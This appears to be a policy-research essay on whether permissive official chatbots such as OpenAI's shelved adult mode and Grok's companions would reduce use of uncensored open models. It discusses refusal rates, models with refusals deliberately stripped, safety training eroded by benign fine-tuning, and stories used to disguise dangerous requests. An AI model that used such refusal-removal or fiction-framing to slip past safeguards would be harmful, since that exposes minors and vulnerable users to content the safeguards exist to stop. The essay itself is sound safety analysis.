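The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes several problems with the planned product. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to make them produce it reliably. When the engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality, which was hard to filter out. Advisers worried that users would form unhealthy attachments. Investors saw a "relatively small upside" for a company that already faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths.

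The age check also misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode"*, which puts ChatGPT's under-18 audience at 100 million a week. At that rate, about 12 million minors could have passed as adults. Not all of them would have looked for erotica, but a mainstream service could still expose far more children to sexual chats than a specialist one.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to retreat. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) describes the company as cutting back risky consumer products to focus on business customers. Altman had announced the feature amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT, so the company may have hoped it would increase use. The investors' view suggests that they expected little revenue from erotica, but it doesn't show how many people wanted it.

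By early September 2026, ChatGPT's adult content option still had no launch date and its restrictions on erotic content remained, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Researchers therefore could not run the main test, which was to check whether roleplayers used uncensored models less after the launch.

The plan's cancellation is a weaker test, because it disappointed people without taking away anything they already had. 10a Labs' data end in early March 2026, before OpenAI shelved the plan, so they can't show whether the cancellation had any effect. The number of new uncensored models jumped in November 2025, when automated software arrived and users still expected ChatGPT to allow erotica. If that expectation had been the main influence, the number should have fallen.

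The number of applications is no better as a test. Programmers published about 30 new applications for uncensored models each month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 by late 2025. 10a Labs found that the growth began to speed up in mid-2025, as Ollama made the models easier to install. OpenAI had already relaxed its written rules by then, but the effect of that change can't be isolated because ChatGPT kept refusing requests and Ollama was improving.

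### Grok and the less restrictive open models

xAI went further than OpenAI in July 2025, when it added animated companions to its chatbot Grok, including one designed to flirt with users. This gave people who wanted sexual roleplay a well-known closed alternative to uncensored models. To learn whether it drew them away from those models, researchers would need to follow the same users before and after the launch, or at least compare how much people used the models in each period. Counts of newly published models aren't enough because they don't measure use.

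One company's permissiveness can also make another more cautious. According to Axios, Grok generated illegal sexual images of children, and users could still make sexualised images of people without their consent after xAI released a fix. This alarmed OpenAI's investors and helped end OpenAI's plan for erotica. Fake images of real people raise different problems from stories about invented adults, but investors and the public may not distinguish between them when they judge a company.

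Some open models have been less restrictive from the start. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) compared how often several models refused politically sensitive requests. Meta's small Llama model was the most likely to refuse outright, while Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI, had one of the lowest refusal rates. The paper suggests Mixtral's rate was low probably because its developers had done no explicit safety tuning.

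People still make uncensored versions of Mistral's models. Among uncensored repositories based on an identified Western model, 10a Labs traced 15% to Mistral's families and 52% to Llama. This suggests that looser rules don't end the demand for versions with no refusals. It doesn't show whether looser rules reduce that demand, because Llama was also more popular and the Mistral figure covers several models with different levels of safety training. The refusal test also didn't include fiction, and a model can discuss politics freely but still refuse to write a sex scene.

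### Safeguards lost by accident

Some people end up with weaker safeguards without wanting them. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could undo safety training in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. In 2024, Hawkins and colleagues tested Gemma 2 and five other official models, and four of the other five also wrote more abusive text after the same harmless fine-tuning. Among those five, the first-generation Gemma changed the most, with abusive replies rising from 1.1% to 8.8%. Llama 2 hardly changed in these tests, so the effect isn't inevitable.

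Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared the official chat version of a small Llama model with eight related models that other people had already published. They scored each one on how well it resisted harmful requests, including attempts to trick it.

| Relative of Llama 3.2 1B | Change in safety score, in points |
|---|---|
| Base model, before Meta's chat and safety training | −17.5 |
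| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 |
| Instruct-v2-FC, for calling software functions | −5.7 |
| Code model | −3.1 |
| CyberXP Agent | −2.0 |
| Model with refusals deliberately removed | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC, for calling software functions | −1.1 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 |

The average loss was 4.9 points, but the first two models account for about four fifths of the total, and the other six lost only about 1.3 points on average. The set also mixes ordinary models with deliberately unsafe ones, so 4.9 points isn't the typical loss from harmless fine-tuning. The models for code and function calls are a better guide, with losses of 1.1 to 5.7 points. Four relatives of a small Qwen model showed no loss in safety on average.

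These losses are modest, but the models were small. Han and Takahashi also favoured well-documented models, so those from careless publishers may show larger losses. None of the models in the table was meant for fiction, but someone who fine-tunes a model on romance novels could still weaken its refusals of hacking requests without noticing.

If official models wrote better adult fiction, fewer people would need to fine-tune them for it, and fewer safeguards would be lost by accident. But people also fine-tune models to get a particular prose style or a more consistent character, and would probably continue even if the official model refused nothing lawful. A developer that wants its safeguards to last therefore needs to make them more resistant to fine-tuning, as well as decide which requests to refuse.

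### Whether keeping roleplayers would reduce harm

Even if a looser policy won back many roleplayers, it might not prevent much serious misuse. Suppose 1,000 people use uncensored models, 600 for fiction, 390 for other lawful purposes and 10 for crime. If official models start to allow adult fiction and half the fiction writers return to them, the number of people using uncensored models falls by 30%, but the 10 criminals remain. The fiction writers who left were unlikely to commit a serious crime just because a model would have helped.

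The policy could still reduce harm indirectly if roleplayers' demand helps keep uncensored models available to criminals. Some evidence suggests that the two groups use the same models. 10a Labs found that the Dolphin family powers about 30% of the applications it identified. One GitHub user built both a hacking chatbot and a malware generator on a Dolphin model. Hartford defends erotic roleplay and novels, but others can use his work for other purposes.

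But criminals don't need a large community of roleplayers to supply them with uncensored models. One person can use automated tools to strip refusals from a model, and existing uncensored models would remain available even if their makers lost interest. The people behind the hacking and malware tools that 10a Labs found would want models without safeguards no matter what official models allowed in fiction.

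More permissive official models could also cause harm, because they would reach many people who would never have installed a model at home, including some who are young or emotionally vulnerable. *OpenAI's NSFW policy* supports erotic chat but says that models with no limits make it easy for people to overstep their own boundaries and get hurt. The post suggests letting users choose a level of explicitness beforehand and set limits the model should never cross. These measures would give adults more control but wouldn't verify users' ages.

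Uncensored models can harm their users too. In an article about Hartford's models, 404 Media reported that Andreessen Horowitz was funding uncensored AI that would tell people how to kill themselves. A roleplayer in distress might be safer with an official model that writes erotica but responds carefully to talk of suicide. This is probably the best safety argument for a narrower refusal policy, because it is about harm to the roleplayers themselves and doesn't depend on them committing crimes.

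Whether it works depends on how well developers can separate lawful fiction from dangerous requests. A sex scene doesn't need instructions for making a weapon, and a thriller can include a bomb-maker without a usable recipe. But some people use stories to disguise dangerous questions, so a model can't accept everything labeled as fiction. OpenAI's difficulty with unwanted sexual scenarios shows that it is hard to train a model even to distinguish acceptable erotica from unacceptable erotica.

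A narrower policy would also make restrictions on uncensored models easier to justify. At present, a hub that removes these models takes away a tool that some adults use for lawful stories. If official models met that need, removal would affect those adults less, but it would still affect people who want uncensored models for privacy, research or control over their own computers.
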